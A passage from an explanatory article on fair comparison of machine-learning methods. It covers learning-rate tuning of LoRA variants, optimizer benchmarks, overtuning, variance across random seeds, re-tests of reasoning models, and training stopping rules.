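They then tested nine variants against the original. Five variants change the starting values of $A$ and $B$, three change the form of the correction, and LoFT changes how training updates the correction. The tests covered four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters on mathematics, coding, common-sense questions and following instructions. They searched learning rates separately for each method, with four values for every tenfold increase.

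Once each method had a suitable learning rate, the large gains disappeared. On mathematics with the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the ten methods' best scores were within 0.84 points of one another. Lee and colleagues tried only four of the variants on the larger models, where the gap between the best and worst method ranged from 0.43 to 1.81 points. When they also varied the rank, the largest gap was 2.15 points.

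Their results for PiSSA show how a fixed learning rate can give misleading results. PiSSA is a variant that builds the starting values of $A$ and $B$ from the most important components of $W$. The table gives accuracy in mathematics for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, with a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | Original LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.00006 | 13.2% | 18.1% |
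| 0.0002 | 17.5% | **20.7%** |
| 0.0006 | **20.5%** | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| 0.002 | 13.3% | 9.6% |

PiSSA leads by 4.6 points at the lowest learning rate in the table, and LoRA leads by 4.3 points at 0.0011. A comparison at one shared rate could therefore have shown either method clearly ahead, depending on the rate chosen. When each method uses its own best rate, they are 0.2 points apart, which is less than the standard deviation between repeated runs (about 0.8 points for each).

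The evidence suggests that most of the published advantage over the original method came from the choice of learning rate. It doesn't show that the original method is the best, since on this model its peak score was the lowest of the five methods, by up to half a point.

*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) independently reached much the same conclusion. It compared LoRA with 20 variants in more than 3,000 experiments, which included language and image classification tasks. With good settings, LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. The learning rate mattered more than any other hyperparameter.

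Lee and colleagues point to an exception in LoRA-One, which they did not test. The LoRA-One paper reported a gain of about 2% over LoRA even after a wide search over learning rates. Lee and colleagues also kept some settings fixed, such as how the learning rate changes during training, and a variant might benefit from tuning these. Some variants may have other merits, such as preserving more of the model's existing knowledge.

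### Why the best learning rates differ

Part of the explanation is the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Take a single weight $w$ whose best value is zero, and let the loss be $\lambda w^2/2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. The slope is $\lambda w$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight to

$$w - \eta\lambda w = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w$$

If $\eta$ is $1/\lambda$, the weight reaches its best value in one step. If $\eta$ is between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$, the weight overshoots but still gets closer with each step. Above $2/\lambda$, each step moves the weight further away. A method with ten times the curvature therefore needs a learning rate about a tenth as large.

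In a real network with many weights, the direction of greatest curvature in the loss limits the learning rate. This curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Lee and colleagues estimated this curvature at the start of training for the five variants that change LoRA's starting values. On Qwen3-0.6B, PiSSA had about 10 times LoRA's curvature, and its best learning rate was 10 times lower. OLoRA and LoRA-GA had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature, but their best learning rates were only about 18 times lower.

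Curvature therefore predicts which of these variants need a lower learning rate, but not exactly how much lower. It also doesn't explain results for methods such as DoRA, which can start with the same curvature as LoRA and differ only later in training. A researcher could use curvature to choose where to start a learning rate search, but would still need to run the search.

### Faster optimizers and an undertuned baseline

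An optimizer is the rule that decides how to change a network's weights after each batch of training data. The standard one for language models is AdamW. It changes each weight $w$ by an amount $\Delta w$:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} + \lambda w\right)$$

Here $m$ is a running average of recent gradients (the slopes of the loss), $v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, called weight decay, pulls each weight towards zero, and in this formula $\lambda$ sets its strength.

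Papers on newer optimizers have often claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. A speedup of 2 means that AdamW needs twice as much training text to reach the same loss. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this advantage to poor tuning of AdamW. Several papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. In one of the study's searches, the best rate was 0.008, about 13 times higher.

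Giving every optimizer the same settings would not have been fair either. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion, which has a similar update rule. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately:

1. They started near the settings recommended in each optimizer's original paper.
2. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a fixed list, and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003.
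3. They went through the hyperparameters repeatedly until no change gave a gain of that size.
4. For larger models, they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with model size or the amount of training text.
5. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted good values from the pattern in the smaller models. A full search for AdamW at this size improved the loss by no more than 0.003, so the prediction worked well in the one case they checked.

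Changing one setting at a time can miss good combinations, but it is far more thorough than copying a recipe.

The fastest alternatives to AdamW were about 1.4 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. At the larger size, the speedup no longer improved results on ordinary benchmarks. With the largest amount of training text, models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%, and those trained with Muon, one of the fastest alternatives, averaged 66.98%.

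A speedup of 1.1 reduces the training text needed by about 9%. That could still save millions of dollars in a large training run, but Muon and similar optimizers also do more computation at each step. Good software can keep this overhead below 10%, though an overhead close to 10% would cancel nearly all of the saving. The developers of Kimi K2, a very large Chinese model, nevertheless chose a version of Muon. None of the study's experiments were near that scale.

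The results for two optimizers support the tuning explanation. Soap's developers had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim of a 1.4-fold speedup was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. Sophia's developers had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but they claimed a twofold speedup, which did not hold up for models below 0.5 billion parameters. Their software had not fully shuffled the training data. This made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than normal, so the rate they found by tuning might not be the best one with other software or data.

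### Two careful studies with different rankings

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi published a study with the same aim, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, in September 2025. They trained about 2,900 models and also tuned each optimizer, but got a different ranking.

| | Semenov and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 0.72 billion parameters | 1.2 billion parameters |
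| Batch size in the most heavily tuned runs | About 16,000 to 131,000 tokens | At least 400,000 tokens |
| Typical learning rates for models of 0.5 to 0.7 billion parameters | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.004 to 0.008 |
| Optimizers in the lead | AdEMAMix and MARS | Muon, Soap and Kron |

The studies disagree partly because Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix. But both studies tested MARS, Muon and Soap, and disagree about whether MARS is better than the other two. MARS adjusts each weight separately, as AdamW does, while Muon and Soap treat all the weights of a layer as a matrix.

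Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size. Small batches give noisy estimates of the gradient, and MARS and AdEMAMix are designed to average out noise, so small batches should favour them. This explanation fits poorly with Semenov and colleagues' results for MARS, which did badly with their smallest batches and improved greatly with larger ones. In their largest experiment, with million-token batches, MARS was second only to AdEMAMix.

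The range of learning rates is a more convincing explanation. In a test on a small model, Semenov and colleagues tried five rates up to 0.002. Soap and D-Muon, an improved version of Muon, did best at 0.002, so they might have done even better at a higher rate. MARS did about equally well at every rate, so the narrow range would have made little difference to its result. Wen and colleagues searched higher rates and, for Muon, also tuned separate rates for different parts of the network. Both choices would help the optimizers that did best in their study.

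Nobody can be sure how much tuning affected the comparison without rerunning one study with the other's search ranges. The studies also used different training text and gave the models passages of different lengths.

Semenov and colleagues also show that other settings can easily reverse a ranking. They compared Soap with AdamW on a 583-million-parameter model. With settings like those in the original Soap paper, Soap came out ahead. AdamW won when they increased the weight decay, removed an extra term from the loss and let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak instead of 10%.

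### Earlier re-evaluations

Similar results go back at least to 2017. The standard network for modelling text was then the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997, but several newer designs had beaten it on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned the LSTM and two of the newer designs with the same automatic tool, which needed about 1,500 trials in one typical case. The scores below are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

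| Network | Earlier published result | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS, a design found by an automatic search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

(All of these networks had between 24 and 28 million parameters.)

The LSTM went from last to first, gaining 10.7 points from the new setup while its rivals gained 3.2 and 4.3. Melis and colleagues think the Highway Network gained less because its developers had already tuned it more, and such extra tuning is hard to avoid while developing a method. They also retrained the best networks with new seeds and concluded that a difference of one point was reliable. The LSTM's lead over NAS is therefore probably real, though small. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently found that a well-tuned ordinary LSTM could beat more complex designs.

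A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to make images by training one network to produce them and another to tell them from real ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) tried 100 hyperparameter settings for each of seven kinds of GAN on four image collections. Most kinds could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and a weaker method with a lot of tuning could beat a stronger one with little. The study found no evidence that any kind was consistently better than an early version from 2014.

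That last conclusion may be too strong. In the paper's results, a later GAN called WGAN had better average scores than the 2014 version on all four collections, although its lead was negligible on one and small on another. Rankings also varied a lot between collections. WGAN GP, a modified WGAN, was clearly the best on photographs of faces but the worst GAN on handwritten digits.

In metric learning, researchers train networks to place similar images close together, for example to find photographs of the same species of bird. Papers had claimed more than twice the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that most methods performed similarly after proper tuning. Many earlier papers had used no validation set, so researchers had chosen settings and checkpoints by accuracy on the test set.

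Some papers also compared methods that used different networks. One widely cited 2017 paper compared its own method on ResNet50 with rival methods on the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 found a matching bird 48.7% of the time, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet.

Musgrave and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters specific to each method but used the same network and learning rate for every method. The LoRA results suggest that sharing a learning rate could hide real differences between methods or create false ones, so re-evaluations need the same scrutiny as the original papers.

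An old method can still be beaten after a series of challengers has failed. The Transformer, which also appeared in 2017, replaced the LSTM in language modelling.

### When tuning fits noise

A larger tuning budget can raise the validation score either because the extra trials include better settings or because one of them does well on the validation examples by chance.

Suppose half of the variance behind the two-point standard deviation in the opening example comes from real differences between settings and half from noise. The best of 50 trials would still appear to be 4.5 points above average, but only half of that lead, about 2.2 points, would be real. The other half would disappear in a test on new data. If the researcher had tuned on the test set, as in much of metric learning, the published score would include all 4.5 points.

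Tuning can even make a model worse. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define overtuning by looking back at every setting that was the best so far on the validation data at some point in the search. Overtuning is the difference between the true error of the final choice and the lowest true error among those earlier choices. Relative overtuning divides this difference by the largest improvement the search had achieved:

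$$\frac{\text{error of the final choice} - \text{lowest error so far}}{\text{error of the first choice} - \text{lowest error so far}}$$

For example, suppose a search starts with a true error of 20%, reaches 15% at its best, and ends with a configuration with an error of 16%. It has lost 1 of the 5 percentage points it gained, so relative overtuning is 1/5, or 0.2. If the final configuration had an error of 21%, relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the researcher would have done better without tuning.

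Schneider and colleagues calculated this figure from the published records of seven earlier studies. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and about 10% had a value above 1. These percentages exclude searches that hardly improved on the first choice, which made up 38.5% of the total.

In a closer analysis of one study, overtuning was more common and more severe with small datasets and flexible models. Longer searches also raised the risk, though the effect levelled off. The most reliable remedy was to replace a single validation set with repeated cross-validation, which splits the data in several ways and averages the results. An earlier study found that another possible remedy, setting aside a second validation set to make the final choice, could do harm because it left less data for the search.

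Repeated cross-validation multiplies the compute needed for every trial, which makes it impractical for large language models. However, there is usually plenty of validation text for these models, so noise in the validation score is probably a smaller problem.

### What counts as equal tuning

Researchers can make tuning equal in at least four ways.

| What every method gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|
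| The same settings | The settings may suit only one method |
| The same number of trials | Trials differ in cost and usefulness |
| The same amount of computation | Methods that are slow to train get fewer trials |
| As much tuning as it needs | The cost is high and the search may still miss the best settings |

The LoRA and optimizer results are a strong case against comparing methods at the same settings. Users who never tune anything would probably start from each method's own recommended settings, so testing each method at those settings is a fairer way to show what such users would get.

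Methods given the same number of trials can still use very different amounts of computing time. In the sentiment experiment, training the neural network took 39 seconds on a GPU, while logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on a CPU, so ten trials of the network take as long as about 250 of logistic regression. Trials also help only if they vary the right setting. With PiSSA on Gemma-3-1B, trying three batch sizes at a learning rate of 0.00002 reached at most 16.1% accuracy, while trying different learning rates at any one of those batch sizes reached about 20.6%.

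Even when methods are tuned with equal computation, researchers may start out knowing more about one than another. Dodge and colleagues note that years of experience with a popular method narrow the range of settings worth trying, and nobody can measure how much computation went into that experience. They conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair. A new method has its own advantage, because its developers know it better than anyone else.

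The right rule for tuning depends on the claim. A researcher who says that a new idea raises the highest attainable accuracy has to compare each method at its best. A company with a week of computing time needs to know which method does best after a week. Plotting expected performance against tuning budget can show both, as long as the curve extends far enough to level off.

Being easy to tune is a merit in a method. Lucic and colleagues accept that equal tuning budgets favour methods with fewer hyperparameters, but they consider this fair because users face the same search. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) found that adding a penalty term sometimes improved results but made the search less efficient, because the term also had to be tuned.

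The Gemma results give a rough estimate of how much this matters. With a batch size of 64, LoRA reached at least 18.5% accuracy at 3 of the 12 learning rates, and PiSSA did so at 4. Someone who tried two of the rates at random would have a 45% chance of reaching that accuracy with LoRA and a 58% chance with PiSSA, although the two methods' best scores are practically equal. But the estimate depends on the range of rates tested, so a developer could make a method look easy to tune by choosing a range that suits it.

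Tuning budgets don't always have to be exactly equal. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method wins with the smaller budget, tuning it more would not change the result. A developer can make a convincing case for a new method without deciding which kind of equality is correct by giving the baseline at least as much tuning, over a range wide enough to include the baseline's best settings. If the new method had the larger budget, its lead could come from the method, the tuning or both.

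## Random initialisation and variation between runs

Even with equal tuning, chance affects a comparison, because a new seed usually changes the score.

### What a seed controls

| Random choice | Stage |
|---|---|
| The network's initial weights | Before training |
| The order of the training examples | Training |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step | Training |
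| Data augmentation, such as flipping or shifting images at random | Training |
| The choice of each next word, at a temperature above zero | Testing |

A result "averaged over ten seeds" can come from ten trained models or from ten rounds of testing on one model. Only the first approach shows how much a training method's results vary between runs.

Training runs with the same seed can still give different results. Computers round decimals, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and a graphics chip adds thousands of numbers at once in an order that can change between runs. These small differences can grow during training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, confirmed an earlier finding that changing one bit of the initial weights can make two networks disagree as much as changing the seed, although the effect depends on the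 length of training. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, got different results with different models of graphics chip and different software versions, and could not make training repeat exactly for one of their five tasks.

Some training runs can be repeated exactly. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), six repeated runs produced weights identical to the last bit. In the robot simulator of *GzDRL* (2026), five runs with one seed gave the same learning curve, while five different seeds gave curves that varied widely. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that fixing the seed doesn't show whether a method would work with another seed. The chosen seed may also favour one method over another.

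### Training runs and test questions

A score can differ from a method's typical accuracy because this run produced an unusually good or bad model, or because the test happened to contain questions that suit the model. For one training run and one randomly drawn test set, the variance of the score is roughly

$$\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between training runs, $p$ is the accuracy and $m$ is the number of test questions.

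On a 30-question test, each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, and at 50% accuracy the limited number of questions alone gives a standard error of about 9 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on training language models, mentions an evaluation on 36 examples whose ranking changed when it grew to 500.

More training runs reduce the error from variation between runs, and more questions reduce the error from the choice of questions. Testing a model repeatedly on the same 30 questions averages out random variation in its answers, but it can't show how the model would do on 30 other questions.

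### How many runs a comparison needs

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores between runs. If two methods get $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

A gap between two methods' mean scores is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain $d$, the gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which requires $n \approx 15.7\,s^2/d^2$ runs per method, where $s$ is the standard deviation of each method's scores across runs. If $s$ is 1 point, detecting a 1-point gain takes about 16 runs per method.

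| Runs per method | Standard error of the difference ($s$ = 1 point) | Smallest significant gap | Real gain with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 points | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The figures scale with $s$, so if $s$ is 5 points, detecting a 3-point gain takes 44 runs. They also hold only if the researcher knows $s$, which is optimistic with few runs. With three runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to six times it.

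### One algorithm that looked like two

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, met this problem early. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times with an algorithm called TRPO, changing only the seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$.

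The result depends on how the ten runs are divided. There are 126 ways to split them into two groups of five, and some will show extreme differences. If ten scores come from a single normal distribution, comparing the top five with the bottom five typically gives a $t$ of about 3.5, which would be significant in an ordinary test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that five runs can mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do. Five runs were many by the standards of the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used more.

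### Which random choices matter most

Bouthillier and colleagues compared sources of variation on five tasks, including classifying images, judging the sentiment of sentences and predicting which protein fragments bind to immune molecules. For each source, such as the initial weights, they trained 200 times, changing only that source's random values.

In one study, the choice of data caused the most variance between runs, as measured by training on examples drawn at random from the whole collection and testing on those left out. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance as the choice of data, and about as much as changing the order of the training examples or repeating the automatic search for hyperparameters. Researchers who change only the initial weights between runs therefore miss most of the uncertainty.

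Extra runs also help less if they share the same arbitrary choices. If the scores of $k$ runs have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand runs are worth only two independent ones. This is close to what Bouthillier and colleagues found when they varied only the initial weights. Even on the task where this worked best, the average became no more precise than two fully independent repetitions, each with its own hyperparameter search.

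Varying everything except the hyperparameter search was much better on most tasks and took no more compute. A hundred such runs took 21 hours, while a hundred runs that each had a new search took 1,070 hours.

### Is a lucky run a better network?

Jordan argues that much of the variation in test accuracy does not reflect real differences between networks. He trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. With 64 passes through the training data, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a gap of 1.4 points between the best and worst runs.

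He then divided the 10,000 test images into two halves to check whether some seeds produced better networks, which should do well on both. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so choosing the best seed would have raised the published score with practically no improvement on new images.

The score varies between runs like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, each with its own bias, because a network's mistakes on different images are nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%.

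This gives a way to estimate the real variation in quality. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of networks that get image $i$ wrong, independent mistakes alone would produce a variance of

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

in the score. Any variance beyond that comes from networks that are better or worse overall. For the 64-pass runs, independent mistakes predict a standard deviation of 0.145 points and the measured one was 0.149. The excess corresponds to a standard deviation in true accuracy of only about 0.03 points.

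Jordan's result holds for networks that have trained for long enough and face test data like their training data. He found a similarly small figure for ImageNet, but also clear exceptions:

| Training and test | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.033 points |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.52 points |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases | 0.21 points |
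| BERT-large, same task | 2.08 points |
| ImageNet networks, ordinary test | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet networks, tested on sketches | 0.257 points |

The figure for sketches fits the earlier finding that ResNet copies tied on ordinary photographs but not on pixelated ones.

Reinforcement learning is often another exception. *Memory or a Clock?* trained agents to navigate small grid worlds and separated differences between seeds from noise in the evaluation. Evaluation noise explained 16% of the variance in final scores for one network design and 37% for another, so most of the variation came from differences between seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a language model repeatedly with different seeds and found that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that papers usually quote.

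Even where Jordan's result applies, noise affects published comparisons. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the difference between two single CIFAR-10 runs has a standard error of 0.21 points. A lead of 0.3 points could easily be luck, whatever causes the variation.

### Re-testing reasoning models

In early 2025, many papers reported that reinforcement learning had made small language models better at mathematics. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested these models under common conditions. They first ran nine models with 20 seeds each on three tests: the 30 problems of AIME 2024, 40 problems from the AMC, another American contest, and 500 problems from the MATH collection. The seeds changed the sampling of answers, while the trained models stayed the same.

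They put the standard deviation between seeds at 5 to 15 points. Most of the standard deviations for AIME and AMC in their main results are between 2 and 7 points, so 15 is probably the difference between a model's best and worst runs. Either way, a single run on AIME can't support a claim of a gain of a few points.

The main comparison used ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for the larger tests, with the same software and type of chip throughout. The table shows some of the models that developers built by further training DeepSeek's R1-Distill 1.5B.

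| Model | AIME 2024: mean (standard deviation) | AIME 2025: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (baseline) | 28.7% (4.8) | 22.3% (5.2) |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% (6.0) | 21.3% (4.2) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% (5.5) | 24.0% (6.4) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% (4.3) | 27.0% (3.7) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% (6.6) | 30.3% (4.3) |

The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the models built on this baseline, only DeepScaleR showed what they considered robust gains across benchmarks. It scored 8 points higher than the baseline on AIME 2025, a difference of nearly four standard errors.

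Some of their negative conclusions may be too harsh. In one chart, they compare the new models' gains with the spread of the baseline's individual rounds, but an average of ten rounds is about three times as precise as a single round. By the formula above, STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors, although they count it as no significant improvement overall. However, with so many models and tests, a few leads that large will appear by chance.

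They also see signs of overfitting in models whose gains shrank on the newer AIME. FastCuRL's lead fell from 7.6 to 4.7 points, but the standard error of that change is 2.9 points, so this drop alone is weak evidence of overfitting.

Gains from other kinds of training held up better. Reinforcement learning often improved base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but usually by less than the developer's instruction training did. The exception was Open Reasoner Zero, which beat the instruction-trained version of its base model on five of the six tests. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions by a stronger model, produced large gains. OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from.

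Averaging over ten seeds reduces the uncertainty from randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. At 28.7% accuracy on 30 random questions, the standard error of one round is 8.3 points. Randomness in the answers accounts for a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which leaves about 6.7 for the choice of questions, since it is the variances that add up. Ten rounds cut the 4.8 points to 1.5 but leave the 6.7 unchanged. Much of the error from the choice of questions cancels when two models answer the same ones, but it matters a great deal if 28.7% is taken as the model's general ability. The re-evaluation also covered only one trained copy of each model, so it didn't test whether DeepScaleR's recipe would work as well with a new training seed.

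### Retrained models and repeated agents

Several papers from 2026 repeated the training. *SD-Search* (2026) trained three search agents with five seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125. Averaged over all the tests, the new method beat one rival by 2.4 points and was level with the other. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) trained each method three times. Its new method led the best baseline by more than either method's standard deviation on all four mathematics tests.

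*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained language models with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. In one setting, 4 of 32 runs gained more than ten points and 12 lost more than ten. Someone who published only the best run could have presented random rewards as a successful training method.

A trained model's score also varies between runs when it works as an agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

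Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In one example, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

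### Intervals and the interquartile mean

The simplest remedy is to publish an interval with the average. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing scores, with repeats allowed, and records how much the average varies across them. For a suite of games, they resample each game's scores separately, so that each game contributes as many scores to every new sample as it did to the original.

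"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (Agarwal et al., 2021) trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. Comparing algorithms reliably by the usual summary, the median over games, took 50 to 100 runs. The paper proposes the interquartile mean instead, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 1.2, 1.5 and 12, where 1 is human level. The mean is 2.0, almost entirely because of one run. The median is 0.5, and the interquartile mean is 0.6.

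The interquartile mean gives narrower intervals than the median because it uses the values of half the scores. But it leaves out the worst quarter, so it is a poor summary for a user who cares about failures. No summary makes up for having very few runs. Bootstrap intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

Runs count as separate samples only if they are independent. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) tested agents in three episodes for each of ten seeds. Because episodes that share a seed are not independent, it averaged the three episodes for each seed and computed its main intervals from the ten averages.

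### Paired comparisons

Comparing two models question by question often gives a much more precise result at no extra cost. Let $b$ be the share of questions that only model A gets right and $c$ the share that only model B gets right. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{m}}$$

Suppose model A scores 90% and model B scores 88% on the same 1,000 questions. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference, so A's lead could be luck. If A alone is right on 3% of the questions and B alone on 1%, the paired standard error is 0.63 points, and the lead is more than three times as large. Researchers can calculate the paired error only if they have both models' individual answers. The result also applies only to these two trained models, since training either one again might reverse it.

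Bouthillier and colleagues pair training runs of methods A and B that use the same data split, then count how often A beats B. They would call A better if the confidence interval for A's win rate lies entirely above 50% and its upper end is above 75%. If scores are normally distributed, a 75% win rate means that A's average lead is about one standard deviation of the scores across runs. In their simulations with 50 pairs, this rule produced a false positive about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements. Comparing single runs, and calling A better if its lead exceeded a typical published gain, missed about 75%.

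### When a researcher can afford only one run

Repeated training often requires too much computing. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on the full set of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one GPU, and training a large language model requires far more computing.

A researcher with one run per method can estimate $s$ from smaller models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models three times per setting and found standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points with 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 with 32 billion. If $s$ is 0.5, a gap between two single runs has to exceed 1.4 points to be significant. The larger model varied less here, but BERT-large varied far more than BERT-base, so estimates from small models are not always reliable.

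Researchers can also repeat only the baseline, especially if it takes less compute to train. With ten baseline runs and one run of the new method, the standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{1+1/10}$, or 1.05$s$, instead of 1.41$s$ with one run each. The ten runs also provide an estimate of $s$, although the new method may vary more than the baseline. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) could run its baseline only twice. It used the difference between the two runs to estimate that the smallest effect it could detect was about 0.03, and made no claims that depended on smaller differences. Two runs give a very rough estimate of $s$, so 0.03 could be too low.

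## Training length and stopping rules

Two laboratories can tune a method equally well and use the same seeds but still publish different scores because they stopped training at different points. Researchers use several stopping rules, and each tends to favour a different kind of method.

| Rule | When training ends | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | After a set number of batches | Methods with slow but effective steps |
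| Fixed computation | After a set number of arithmetic operations | Methods that need little arithmetic, even if chips run them slowly |
| Fixed time | After a set number of hours | Methods with fast software |
| Early stopping | When the validation score has not improved for a set period | Methods that improve quickly and steadily |
| Best saved checkpoint | After a set length, but the checkpoint with the best validation score counts | Methods whose scores jump up and down |
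| Time to a target | When the validation score reaches a set value | Methods that get just past that value quickly |

Many papers name none of these and say only that they trained "to convergence", meaning until the loss stopped falling.

### Why convergence is not a definite point

The loss of a modern network levels off at a height that depends on the learning rate. Take again a single weight whose best value is zero. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the slope, so with a constant learning rate the weight never settles and keeps jittering around zero. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the learning rate $\eta$ is small, the average loss levels off at about

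$$\frac{\eta s^2}{4}$$

Halving the learning rate halves this remaining loss. A flat curve therefore shows only that training cannot reduce the loss further at the current learning rate, and lowering the rate will often make the loss fall again.

Most training recipes lower the learning rate according to a plan. A common one is cosine decay:

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

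where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the planned number of steps. Halfway through a run of 100,000 steps, the rate is still half its peak. In a run planned for 50,000 steps, it has reached zero by then. The two models have seen the same amount of data, but the one that has finished its decay will usually be better.

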